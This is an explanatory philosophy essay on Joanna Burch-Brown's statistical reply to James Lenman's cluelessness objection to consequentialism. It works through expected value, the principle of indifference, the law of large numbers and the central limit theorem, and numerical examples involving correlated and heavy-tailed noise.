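# Burch-Brown's "Clues for Consequentialists" and the cluelessness objection

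## What is the cluelessness objection to consequentialism?

Consequentialism is the view that the moral status of an act depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of its alternatives. The cluelessness objection is that this view gives no guidance, because we cannot know most of the consequences of our acts. The philosopher James Lenman gave the objection its best-known form in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). Joanna Burch-Brown replied in "Clues for Consequentialists" (2014), published in the journal *Utilitas*. The worry is at least a century old, and by 2014 consequentialists had tried several ways to answer it.

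### Actual and expected consequences

An action's consequences include all its effects, near and far. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) describes the standard view, on which we compare what would happen if an agent did one thing with what would happen if she did another, perhaps until the end of history.

A consequentialist can make that comparison in two ways. Objective consequentialism ranks acts by the consequences they would actually have. Subjective consequentialism ranks them by expected value, the average value of their possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The two rankings can differ. Suppose a doctor can prescribe one drug that is certain to relieve a rash, or another that has a 90% chance of clearing it completely and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably have better consequences, but the first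 has a much higher expected value, and any sensible doctor would prescribe it. Lenman's argument is strongest against objective consequentialism, and ranking acts by expected value looks like the natural way to avoid it.

### Richard and Angie

Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's central story at length. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie. He finds her hiding in a house about to burn and spares her on a whim of compassion. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Hitler's millions of victims also suffered because of Richard's mercy, and by consequentialist standards perhaps Richard should have killed her.

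The arithmetic of descent suggests that Richard's bad luck was not unusual. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and Shiller estimates that Hitler's family tree has about 2<sup>100</sup> places in Angie's generation. That is about a million trillion trillion, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places. Most people of that era who had any twentieth-century descendants had Hitler among them.

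Sparing Angie was an identity-affecting act, meaning one that changes which people will later exist. Killings and matchmaking are obvious examples, but trivial acts can also do this indirectly. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time. They hold up some people and let others through, if only by seconds, and those people in turn affect who runs into whom. Some of the people affected will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does that the other would not have done, including having children, is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

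The number of changed people then at least doubles with each generation, so one changed person leads to more than a billion after thirty generations. The actual growth is even faster, because each new person also delays and jostles strangers who are about to conceive children.

None of this would matter much if different people went on to produce roughly the same history. Tolstoy thought something like this about Napoleon and other "great men". Cowen (2006), in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, finds it implausible, and notes that the opposing view requires only that a very small number of individuals make a difference to the course of events. Without Hitler, Lenin and Mao, the twentieth century would probably have gone very differently. Shiller objects that if some events are objectively chancy, Richard's mercy may have raised the chance of Hitler's birth without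 raising the chance of someone much like Hitler, just as placing a card on top of the deck makes no difference once somebody shuffles. But Lenman set objective chance aside, and most of his critics have accepted his claim about the scale of the hidden effects.

### Lenman's argument

Lenman divides the consequences of an act into visible ones, which the agent can foresee, and invisible ones, which the agent cannot know at all. The argument uses this division and goes roughly as follows.

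1. Most morally important acts, and a great many trivial ones, either change who will later exist or help to cause acts that do.
2. Such acts have massive effects on later history, and their visible consequences are a tiny part of the total.
3. We cannot tell whether the invisible consequences of an act are better or worse than those of its alternatives.
4. If consequentialism is true, the moral status of an act depends on the total.
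5. So, if consequentialism is true, a visible benefit gives us hardly any reason to choose the act that brings it about.
6. An adequate moral theory must be able to guide action.
7. So consequentialism is not an adequate moral theory.

MIT's *Notes on Lenman* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, gives a version of the objection that readers may prefer if they think premise 6 asks too much of a moral theory. In this version, Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was identity-affecting on an enormous scale, so if consequentialism is true, it is nearly impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. But it is not at all hard to tell, so consequentialism is false.

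The good and bad invisible effects of an act almost certainly do not balance out. Greaves uses the theory of random walks to show why. If each hidden effect adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the others, the total's average distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. It is about 8 units after a hundred effects, 80 after ten thousand, and 800 after a million. Although many of the effects cancel, the remainder soon becomes much larger than the good of one safe road crossing. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that one act has better actual consequences than another.

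Lenman supports step 5 with a story about D-Day, which Cowen retells. A commander must choose between two beaches. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilization may depend on the choice, but the commander has no military reason to favour either. The commander knows that landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog's injury is at best an extremely weak reason to land at beach B. If Lenman's wider argument is right, consequentialists are always in the commander's position, and any good they can foresee, even saving a child's life, gives them at best an extremely weak reason to act.

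### The expected-value reply and the principle of indifference

The obvious reply is that unknown effects cancel in expectation, though not in fact. Norcross (1990) made this point in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, a decade before Lenman wrote. In his example, a dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A coin toss, whose result the visitor will never learn, determines whether a second prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate or meets the opposite one. Choosing life for Smith saves one and a half lives in expectation, and choosing death saves half a life. With a third prisoner and a separate coin, the figures become two and one. With *n* extra prisoners, they are 1 + *n*/2 and *n*/2. The difference is always one life, and Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear with seven million extra prisoners as with one.

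Norcross is surely right about the prisoners. But the visitor can assign a probability of one half because a coin toss is known to settle the matter. No coin toss decides whether helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, so a probability of one half would need some other justification there.

According to Greaves, the reply requires that, for any possible hidden effect, the agent's credence (degree of belief) that the first act would bring it about and the second would not equals her credence in the reverse. The effect then adds equally to the expected value of each act, so only foreseeable effects can make those values differ. The only justification for equal credences is that we have no more reason to believe one possibility than the other. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence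 does not favor any of them. Lenman answers that the principle is false.

The unrestricted principle of indifference is inconsistent, as a simple example from Greaves shows. Someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, and all we know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. If we divide the possibilities into red and not red, we have no evidence favouring either, so the probability of red is 1/2. If we instead list ten possible colours, we have no evidence favouring any of them, so the probability of red is 1/10. The principle therefore gives the same event two different probabilities.

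It is not always obvious which way of dividing the possibilities is the natural one. Turquoise, for example, could count as a separate colour or as a kind of blue. Continuous quantities raise the same problem. If we know only that a square has sides of at most two metres, spreading probability evenly over lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the side is under one metre, while spreading it evenly over areas gives 1/4. Difficulties like these have led many philosophers, not only Lenman, to drop the principle entirely, although Greaves thinks that a restricted version survives.

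Chappell, in a post also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that the consequentialist need not rely on any such principle. On this view, saving a child has a visible expected value of one life, and the sceptic must show why we should revise that figure. This is too quick, because an expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, and leaving out the invisible ones treats their net contribution as zero. Zero may well be the right number, but that assumption needs a defence.

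Chappell is more persuasive on two of Lenman's other complaints. Lenman calls it "a sophistry" to treat a zero that reflects total ignorance like a zero that reflects knowledge that little is at stake. Chappell agrees that the two situations differ, but replies that the difference should affect how anxious we are and how much we want more information, not what we choose. And if Lenman means that a visible benefit counts for less because the invisible stakes are so large, he is mistaken, because a life is worth the same however much else is at stake.

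A further difficulty, which is harder to dismiss, is explaining why a consequentialist should care about expected value at all. According to the MIT handout, Lenman argues that the only available justification is that agents who follow expected value actually bring about better results. But that is a claim about actual consequences, which we are supposed to be clueless about.

### Other replies before 2014

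An older line of defence was to deny that the distant effects are large. Moore, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), suggested that the effects of an act may thin out with time into "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart said in 1973 that remote consequences soon approach zero, like the last ripples on a pond. Smart also thought that more than utilitarianism depended on this. W. D. Ross's theory, which recognises a duty of beneficence alongside other duties, would be in trouble too, since anyone who cares about doing good needs some idea of what does good. (Lenman's response for non-consequentialists is that they should ordinarily not regard invisible consequences as a moral concern at all.)

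The facts about conception refute the ripples postulate. The number of people whose identity depends on an act grows with each generation, and their lives matter no less than ours. Moore can perhaps be forgiven, since little was known about genetics when he wrote, and he was less committed to the idea than his critics suggest. Burch-Brown complains in a note that Lenman reads Moore as an optimist about guidance, although the passage comes from a highly cautionary discussion. The text mostly supports her. Moore does remark that in most cases our choice seems to make no great difference a hundred years later, but he says only that this might "perhaps" be shown. He adds, much as Lenman himself concludes, that without a proof we have no rational ground for calling one act even probably right and another wrong.

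Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, accepts that we cannot predict long-term consequences or defend the principle of indifference independently, but argues that practical rationality cannot do without the principle. She compares it with induction, which P. F. Strawson took to be part of what it is to be rational and so in no need of outside support. If she is right, Lenman's argument threatens everyone who makes decisions under uncertainty. The red book example is still a problem, however, because a principle that yields contradictions cannot be part of rationality as it stands, and the comparison with induction does not show which version of the principle is.

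*Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (Dorsey, 2012) also defends consequentialism by analogy, arguing that cluelessness should worry consequentialists no more than scepticism worries realists. Few of us stop believing in an external world because we cannot refute the sceptic. Dorsey's argument protects the truth of consequentialism more than its usefulness. The two cases may also not be parallel, because the sceptic points only to the possibility that we are deceived, whereas Lenman gives positive reasons to believe that our actions have massive invisible effects.

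Cowen tries to show that consequentialism can still guide at least some acts. If a suicide bomber is about to detonate a nuclear device in midtown Manhattan, surely we should stop the bomber, even though doing so will change who is born in the future and may produce another Hitler. Cowen attributes the intuitive force of the D-Day case to what he calls the Principle of Roughness. If we judge Mozart and Beethoven roughly equal, discovering one more short piano piece by Beethoven does not settle who is better, but discovering fifty more symphonies as good as the Fifth would. Likewise, a dog's leg may not be enough to decide between the beaches, but the lives of a hundred civilians should be. Cowen adds that we usually know something about the larger stakes. If beach A is better for the invasion in a windstorm, even a small chance of one gives us a reason to choose it. The resulting view is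 "big event consequentialism", on which large benefits keep their importance and small ones may lose some of it.

Burch-Brown is not convinced, because larger acts may also have comparably larger hidden consequences, leaving the ratio of hidden to visible effects the same as for small acts. Cowen could answer that helping one old lady already changes most of the distant future, so a bomb can change only so much more. That would narrow the gap between visible and invisible effects for large acts but not close it, because even several million lives are few compared with everyone who may live later. Burch-Brown's own argument therefore rests on statistical patterns across many acts rather than on the size of any one act.

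## How does Burch-Brown argue that some patterns of action have better consequences?

Burch-Brown, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks Lenman's objection is too pessimistic "for reasons to do with statistical theory". In *Clues for Consequentialists* she argues that some ways of acting can reasonably be expected to turn out better than others on the whole, and that this gives us good reason to recommend strategies based on the better ones.

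Both claims are about types of act, not about what a particular act will cause. Shiller summarises the paper as saying that individual acts may have massive and unpredictable consequences, but that we can still know something about the typical consequences of types of act. Burch-Brown needs to show only that sparing people tends to turn out better than killing them, not that Richard's mercy to Angie turned out for the best, or even that it probably did.

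Such a claim would also help meet Lenman's demand for evidence that people who follow expected value actually bring about better results. Over a long enough run of choices, a small average advantage very probably shows up in the actual total.

In *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, Silva describes how a consequentialist might argue from a claim about a type of act to a claim about a single act: acts of this type have usually turned out best so far, so this one will very likely turn out best in the long run, and therefore it will. Silva objects to the last step. Someone with a ticket in a huge lottery has excellent evidence that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this, because she would win if a few balls fell slightly differently. Silva thinks our beliefs about the long-run results of single acts are just as fragile.

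Burch-Brown's thesis does not include that last step. It also omits the middle step, since a type of act can have better consequences on average without being very likely to have them on any given occasion.

### The two theorems

The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean approaches that mean as the number of draws grows. The mean for a fair die is 3.5. One roll could give anything from 1 to 6, but the average of 100 rolls has about a 95% chance of falling between 3.17 and 3.83. For 10,000 rolls, the 95% range is about 3.47 to 3.53.

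According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities of finite variance is approximately normally distributed, meaning its probabilities follow a bell curve, even when those of the individual quantities do not. For example, a single die is equally likely to show any face, but with two dice there are six ways to roll a total of 7 and only one way to roll a 2. As we add more dice, the middle totals become more and more likely compared with the extremes.

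The width of the curve grows with the square root of the number of dice. It is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance from the mean. The total of 100 dice has a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of about 17. For 10,000 dice, the mean is 35,000 and the standard deviation is about 171. Adding dice therefore makes the total harder to predict in absolute terms, but much easier in proportion to its size.

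Suppose we replace the 1 on a fair die with a second 2. In a single roll against an ordinary die, the altered die has 16 chances in 36 of winning, 14 of losing and 6 of tying. This advantage is small, but if we roll each die 1,000 times, the altered one has about a 99% chance of having the higher total. So we can know which die to choose even though we can't predict any of the rolls.

### Dice, climate and complex systems

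Both theorems apply to draws from a probability distribution, and it is not obvious that the consequences of our acts resemble such draws. To address this, Burch-Brown turns to the philosopher Michael Strevens, who tries to explain in *Bigger than Chaos* (2003) why systems with many interacting parts often behave in simple ways.

A wheel of fortune illustrates the kind of explanation Strevens has in mind. Suppose the wheel has many narrow sections, alternately red and black. Whether it stops on red depends on exactly how fast someone spins it, and a tiny change in speed can turn red into black. So any small range of speeds contains about as many that lead to red as to black, and people who usually spin at quite different speeds will all get red about half the time. Strevens extends this approach to gases and animal populations. Whether a fox eats a particular rabbit this month depends on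 countless details, but the number of rabbits may still follow a fairly simple law.

Burch-Brown takes up the proposal that simple behaviour emerges when the small factors affecting an outcome are numerous and independent enough, or when the connections between them "tend to wash out". Her examples are dice and climate. How a die lands depends on its position, speed and spin, and on the surface of the table. Nobody can keep track of all this, yet each face comes up about a sixth of the time. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Berlin on a given day two years from now, but we can be very confident that July there will be warmer than January.

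The climate comparison is particularly useful against Lenman because he appeals to causal systems that are "extremely sensitive to very small and localized variations" (quoted in Friederich 2025, *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*). The weather is the standard example of such a system, and it still has a climate, so sensitivity to small changes does not rule out stable patterns.

Friederich's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation helps to explain this, although he does not apply it to Burch-Brown. A causal relation is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would disrupt it. If Greaves's helpful pedestrian delays traffic and a child named Max is later born as a result, his birth also depends on an enormous number of other things happening just as they did. Smoking, by contrast, causes lung cancer in people with many different genes and surroundings. We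 cannot say which smokers will develop the disease, but we can be confident that fewer people will develop it if fewer people smoke. A pattern of action can thus have reliable effects even though nobody can predict them in the individual case.

This reasoning differs from the principle of indifference. On Strevens's account, red and black are equally probable because of how the wheel works, not because we know nothing that favours either. Burch-Brown also cites Strevens's *Inferring Probabilities from Symmetries* (1998), in which he argues that such inferences rest on experience of physical mechanisms and that the principle of indifference cannot explain them. If the consequences of our acts are relevantly similar, consequentialists have a source of probabilities that does not depend on ignorance.

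It is far from certain that this condition holds, and in a note Burch-Brown admits that she needs an important assumption, namely that we can appropriately treat the events in question *as if* they had an underlying probability distribution. By this she means that treating them this way gives us predictive power. She acknowledges that philosophers disagree about which events qualify, and that it is hard to specify exactly when small influences will wash out.

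The words "as if" make the assumption weaker than it may seem, since even a fully deterministic die can satisfy it. Burch-Brown therefore does not need the objective chances that Lenman set aside. Shiller, who uses similar statistics for a different purpose, does need them. If history is full of objectively chancy events, each act leaves open an enormous number of possible futures. Shiller argues that these typically resemble a random sample of all the futures that were open before the act, and that large random samples closely resemble the population they come from. Two alternative acts would then leave open much the same range of futures in much the same proportions. This would make the hidden effects of single acts far less worrying, while Burch-Brown's argument allows those effects to be as unpredictable as Lenman thinks.

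Burch-Brown adds that small influences must have washed out whenever long-run outcomes follow a clear probability distribution. We can therefore sometimes infer that they wash out without being able to explain it. Long records support this inference for dice and climate. We have no comparable record of the total consequences of our acts, which continue until the end of history, so the assumption that small influences wash out has to rest largely on analogy.

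### A numerical example

A simple calculation, which is not Burch-Brown's own, illustrates what repetition could achieve if the assumption holds. Suppose that acts of some kind, such as helping strangers in difficulty, are better than their alternatives by an average of one unit of value (*d* = 1), counting both visible and invisible effects. Hidden effects also add random noise to each act, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s* = 100, and this noise is independent from act to act.

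For a single act, the noise is typically far larger than the average advantage. Over *n* acts, however, the expected total advantage is *nd*, while the standard deviation of the total is only *s*√*n*. When *n* is large, the total is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so the chance that it is positive is approximately Φ(*d*√*n*/*s*). Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal quantity falls below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean.

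| Number of acts | Expected total advantage | Standard deviation of total | Chance of doing better in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 50.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 84.1% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 97.7% |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 30,000 | 99.9% |

The figure for one act assumes that the noise is itself normally distributed, since the central limit theorem cannot help with a single draw.

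The hidden effects never cancel out. Their typical total grows from 100 units to 30,000 down the table, in proportion to the square root of the number of acts, as in Greaves's random walk. But the expected advantage grows in direct proportion to the number of acts, so it eventually exceeds the typical total of the hidden effects.

Individual acts remain almost as unpredictable as coin tosses. Out of 10,000 acts, we should expect only about 5,040 to do better than their alternatives and 4,960 to do worse. Yet there is an 84% chance that the 10,000 acts together do better. So Burch-Brown can defend a pattern of action without claiming to know much about any single act in it.

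In *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences*, Elgin uses similar mathematics against consequentialists. Suppose the foreseeable consequences of act A are 10 units better than those of act B, and each act also has 1,000 unforeseen consequences that are as likely to be good as bad. According to Elgin, B then has a greater than 40% chance of being the better act, and this rises towards 50% as the number of unforeseen consequences grows. That is correct for one choice. But if each unforeseen consequence is worth one unit, someone who faces 100 independent choices like this and always picks A has about a 99% chance of doing better in total than someone who always picks B.

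The number of acts required depends heavily on the noise. If *s* were 1,000 instead of 100, it would take a million acts to reach 84%. Even with *s* = 100, a person performing one such act a day would need about 27 years to reach 10,000 acts and 110 years to reach 40,000. A hundred people could perform 40,000 in 400 days. If the acts are independent, the argument is therefore much stronger for practices that many people share than for one person's occasional good deeds.

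Neither theorem shows that *d* is positive. If a practice does harm on average, including its hidden effects, repeating it makes a bad total more and more certain. Burch-Brown therefore needs evidence, besides the mathematics, about which patterns are advantageous.

### Which strategies does the argument favour?

Burch-Brown uses "strategy" broadly, much as Lenman uses "policy". Trying directly to maximize expected utility, following a rule, and developing a particular side of one's character are all strategies. A strategy need not be conscious or aim at good consequences. People who are affectionate towards their friends usually act out of love, not for the greater good, but a consequentialist can still recommend affection as a good strategy.

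This is broader and requires less knowledge than rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if the best set of rules forbids it. *Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?* extends Lenman's challenge to rule consequentialists, using a case from Derek Parfit. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and you can save the child's life only by crushing a stranger's toe without his consent. Parfit believes this would be justified, but it is hard to see how we could know that rules permitting it would have the best consequences if everyone accepted them.

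Repetition does not help much with that question, because humanity does not repeatedly adopt a universal moral code and compare the results. Burch-Brown claims only that some patterns tend to have better consequences, which does not require us to identify the best possible code. But moving from acts to strategies does not by itself tell us which strategies have better consequences. Anyone who recommends a strategy of keeping promises, for example, needs some reason to think that keeping them does more good than breaking them.

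Burch-Brown ends the paper by discussing which strategies her argument supports, and her notes point to two relevant considerations. One is expectation effects, the benefits of people being able to rely on a practice, for which she cites John Harsanyi, Jonathan Riley and Brad Hooker. If people kept their promises only when doing so seemed best at the time, a farmer would be unwise to rely on a buyer's promise when planting a crop. One broken promise may do little damage to general trust, and nobody can trace all its consequences, but a widespread habit of keeping promises makes planning easier in the same way again and again.

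In the numerical example, such benefits are part of the average advantage *d*, not the noise, which is presumably why they matter to Burch-Brown's argument. They count in favour of stable rules and dispositions, and against deciding every case afresh, because other people can more easily rely on conduct they can predict.

The second consideration concerns climate policy. Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow proposed "stabilization wedges" in 2004 as a way to hold carbon emissions roughly level for fifty years with existing technology. Each wedge is a measure, such as doubling the fuel economy of cars or greatly expanding wind power, that would grow until it prevented a billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Seven wedges would be enough. Burch-Brown says that considerations like hers "might add support" to this approach, a suggestion she credits to Socolow.

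The connection is probably diversification. Suppose we expect each of seven wedges to save one unit of emissions, with a standard deviation of half a unit, and that they succeed or fail independently. Together they should save seven units, with a standard deviation of about 1.3. If we relied instead on one large measure with the same proportional uncertainty, the expected saving would still be seven units, but the standard deviation would be 3.5. The wedges would lose much of this advantage if they all depended on the same thing, such as continued political support for cutting emissions.

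## Does the statistical argument succeed?

Elgin and Greaves have both published calculations that seem to undermine Burch-Brown's argument. There is also published work on the worry about hidden bias, mostly about the principle of indifference. The problems of dependence, heavy tails and the choice of act type are tests of the reconstruction and its numerical example, not published criticisms of her paper.

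### One act and many acts

Elgin argues against Shelly Kagan, who thought it reasonable to assume that unforeseen good and bad consequences roughly balance out. If acts A and B each have 1,000 unforeseen consequences, B has a more than 40% chance of being better even though A's foreseeable consequences are better by 10 units. Extending the calculation raises B's chance to about 49% with 100,000 unforeseen consequences per act, and to 49.9% with ten million. Elgin concludes that acting on foreseeable consequences is "barely more reliably good than acting completely at random". Greaves reaches much the same conclusion with a random-walk argument.

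Burch-Brown can accept both results, because they concern the number of consequences a single act has, while her argument concerns the number of acts. If an act has more unforeseen consequences, the noise grows but the act's expected advantage doesn't, so the chance that it turns out better falls towards 50%. Performing more acts increases both, but the expected advantage grows faster than the noise. To have about a 98% chance of doing better in total, someone who always chooses A needs 80 independent choices when each act has 1,000 unforeseen consequences, 8,000 when each has 100,000, and 800,000 when each has ten million.

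The statistical argument is less reassuring than these numbers make it look. Changing one person's identity leads to more than a billion changed identities within thirty generations. If each change independently adds or subtracts the value of one life, the total effect has a standard deviation of about 32,000 lives. Even a practice that saves a life every time would need a billion acts to have an 84% chance of doing better overall. Helping people across roads would take far more acts.

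Why should the success of a policy matter to someone who will choose only once, or who cannot wait for a billion repetitions? Zhao discusses a similar problem in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. An official can choose between two responses to an outbreak that has infected 1,000 people. The risky response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of saving nobody, while the safe response will certainly save 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the risky response has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the safe one. But an official who expects a single outbreak may think the other 99 irrelevant, and a risk-averse official may give extra weight to the 2.8% chance.

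Zhao's solution is to treat each choice as part of a long series of varied decisions, made over a lifetime or by all agents. All but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer that every decision in the series maximize expected value. To the extent that our preferences about the series should guide each choice, we should maximize expected value each time. This fits well with Burch-Brown's focus on strategies, but a sceptic will question whether preferences about the series should guide each choice.

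Expected value offers a more direct link. If every act in a practice adds *d* to the expected total, a single act has an expected advantage of *d* whether or not anyone repeats it. That helps only if expected value matters apart from the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* mentions the view that maximizing expected value is part of what means-end rationality is. It also describes representation theorems, which aim to show that anyone whose preferences meet certain rational constraints maximizes expected utility. But as Zhao points out, "utility" in this sense can include an aversion to risk, so an official can meet those constraints and still prefer to save 400 people for certain.

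A weaker principle is enough. In Elgin's model the hidden effects of both acts have the same distribution, and A has ten extra units. A is therefore at least as likely as B to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance. Even a very risk-averse agent should choose A, because the hidden effects make B just as risky. This gives a reason to choose A even when the choice is made only once, although A has an almost even chance of turning out worse. The argument assumes that the hidden effects do not favour B.

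### Hidden bias

Let *v* be the average visible advantage of a type of act and *b* its average hidden effect, so that *d* = *v* + *b*. If helping strangers has *v* = 1 and *b* = −2, then *d* = −1, and in the numerical example 10,000 such acts together have an 84% chance of making things worse. Burch-Brown needs *b* to be greater than −*v*, though it need not be zero.

One way to defend this is to return to the principle of indifference, which Greaves thinks Lenman rejected too quickly. The paradoxes show that an unrestricted principle is false, but almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. If all you know about a coin is that it has a heads side and a tails side, any credence in heads other than 1/2 seems arbitrary. Greaves adds that medicine relies on similar reasoning. To draw conclusions from a trial, statisticians need prior probabilities, and they usually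 start with "flat" ones that favour no answer. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

The coin is a better example than the medical trial. A large trial will lead to much the same conclusion from a wide range of priors, so patients can often trust the result without assuming that a flat prior was correct. We have no data on the distant effects of helping old ladies that could make our priors matter so little.

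Greaves argues that indifference applies to the old lady's case because, for any story in which helping her leads to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves admits that we do not yet know how to state the restricted principle, but thinks we can recognise clear cases like this one.

Friederich replies that the probabilities are not exactly equal even here. Someone who helps the lady is more likely to have befriended her five years later, or to have fallen in love with her son. He suggests a looser test, on which a case counts as simple cluelessness if the agent has no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) goes further, arguing that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails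 and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

Friederich's test is closer to what Burch-Brown needs, since she can tolerate a small bias. But we can have no reason to think that *b* is substantially negative without knowing that it isn't. If we know nothing about *b*, perhaps our best estimate should be zero, but the average result of many acts will still approach *v* + *b*, whatever *b* actually is.

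In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthony DiGiovanni makes the related point that we are not entitled to treat the consequences we are unaware of as precisely symmetric just because we don't know their net direction. One reply is that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them. That is right, but we can suspect a bias without knowing its direction.

Physical symmetry provides better support for at least some of the assumption. Suppose a kind act delays a couple by ten seconds and they conceive a different child. Conception does not depend on the reason for the delay, and a ten-second delay caused by a quarrel would have reshuffled the same genes. Our knowledge of reproduction, rather than our ignorance, therefore gives us reason to think that the new child comes from the same distribution as the child who would otherwise have existed. Burch-Brown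 takes this kind of reasoning from Strevens.

The statistical argument is harder to apply to killing and saving. If Richard kills Angie, he replaces one set of descendants with another, and he may also make the population smaller for some time. Whether a smaller population tends to be good or bad depends on the effects of additional people, and facts about conception don't settle that. Greaves would class many such cases as complex cluelessness. This is awkward for Burch-Brown, because killings are among the morally important acts that Lenman had in mind.

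### Dependence and heavy tails

The numerical example assumed that the noise was independent from act to act, with *d* = 1 and *s* = 100. Suppose instead that the noise in any two acts has a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the total is then the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances:

*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρs*² = *ns*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the total is still approximately normal, the chance that it is positive is

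Φ(*d*√*n* / (*s*√(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))).

When *ρ* is zero, this is the original formula. When *ρ* is positive, the chance approaches Φ(*d*/(*s*√*ρ*)) as *n* grows. For *ρ* = 0.01 the limit is Φ(1/(100 × 0.1)) = Φ(0.1), or about 54%.

| Number of acts | Chance of doing better if noise is independent | Chance if correlation is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 54.0% |
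| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 54.0% |

With this correlation, any number of acts is statistically equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. Reaching 84% would require a correlation below 0.0001, which is far too small to detect in practice.

An unknown bias has the same effect. Suppose our uncertainty about *b* is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 units. Since *b* is common to every act of the type, it accounts for 10² of each act's total variance of 100², so the effects of any two acts have a correlation of 0.01. The principle of indifference cannot remove this ceiling, because the calculation already assumes that the expected value of *b* is zero. The practice still has an expected advantage of one unit per act, but we lose the assurance that this advantage will eventually show up in the actual total.

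Much of the noise from hidden effects comes from changes in who exists, and this noise may be almost uncorrelated even though all the people concerned share one future. A war in the twenty-third century might make all the hidden effects larger, but their correlation would be zero if each were still equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the others. The effects that threaten Burch-Brown's argument are those that push in the same direction each time, such as a practice's effect on population size.

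Some forms of dependence between the acts' hidden effects even help Burch-Brown's argument. If one act is enough to reshuffle distant history at random, the next act reshuffles it again but does not make it more random. Leaving aside the acts' average advantage, let *X*<sub>0</sub> be the value of the distant future with none of the acts, and *X*<sub>*k*</sub> its value after *k* acts. The hidden effect of act *k* is *X*<sub>*k*</sub> − *X*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. When we add up the effects of *n* acts, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is *X*<sub>*n*</sub> − *X*<sub>0</sub>.

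If the values are independent draws from one distribution, the total noise is therefore no larger for a million acts than for one. The chance of doing better becomes Φ(*nd*/*s*), again assuming normality. It would then take a hundred acts, rather than 10,000, to reach an 84% chance, and the number of life-saving acts needed would fall from a billion to about 32,000. This model is surely too simple, but it suggests that adding new noise for every act may exaggerate the problem.

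Independence is not enough if extreme outcomes are too common. The law of large numbers requires a finite mean, and the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, does not have one. The average of a million independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, because a few enormous values dominate the rest. If the noise in our example were Cauchy with a scale of 100, one act would have a 50.3% chance of doing better than its alternative, and a million acts together would have the same chance of doing better than their alternatives.

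Less extreme distributions have a finite mean but infinite variance. Their averages still converge, but more slowly. If the noise in the total grew with *n*<sup>2/3</sup> instead of √*n*, it would take a million acts instead of 10,000 for the expected advantage to equal the noise.

The value of the future could conceivably behave like this. Wilkinson points out in *The unexpected value of the future* that some probability distributions over the future's total value leave its expected value undefined. That would be a problem for anyone who ranks acts by expected value, including Burch-Brown. But stochastic dominance does not require a mean, so an act with a visible advantage could still be the better choice if its hidden effects had the same heavy-tailed distribution as those of its alternative.

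A limit on how much value the future can contain would make the mean and variance finite, but it might still take too many repetitions for the average result to become reliable. In another of Zhao's examples, a donor offers to toss a coin until it lands tails and to pay for one child's inoculation if this happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The alternative is to inoculate ten children for certain. Without a limit, the gamble has infinite expected value. If there are only about ten million children to inoculate, its expected value is 12.5 children, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. The gamble would have to be repeated about two million times before its total expected advantage over the certain option equalled the standard deviation of the total.

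### Evidence and types of act

We have records for dice and climate, but no comparable record of total consequences. With *s* = 100, we would need roughly 40,000 complete and independent comparisons between an act and its alternative to distinguish an average advantage of one unit from zero, and we don't have any.

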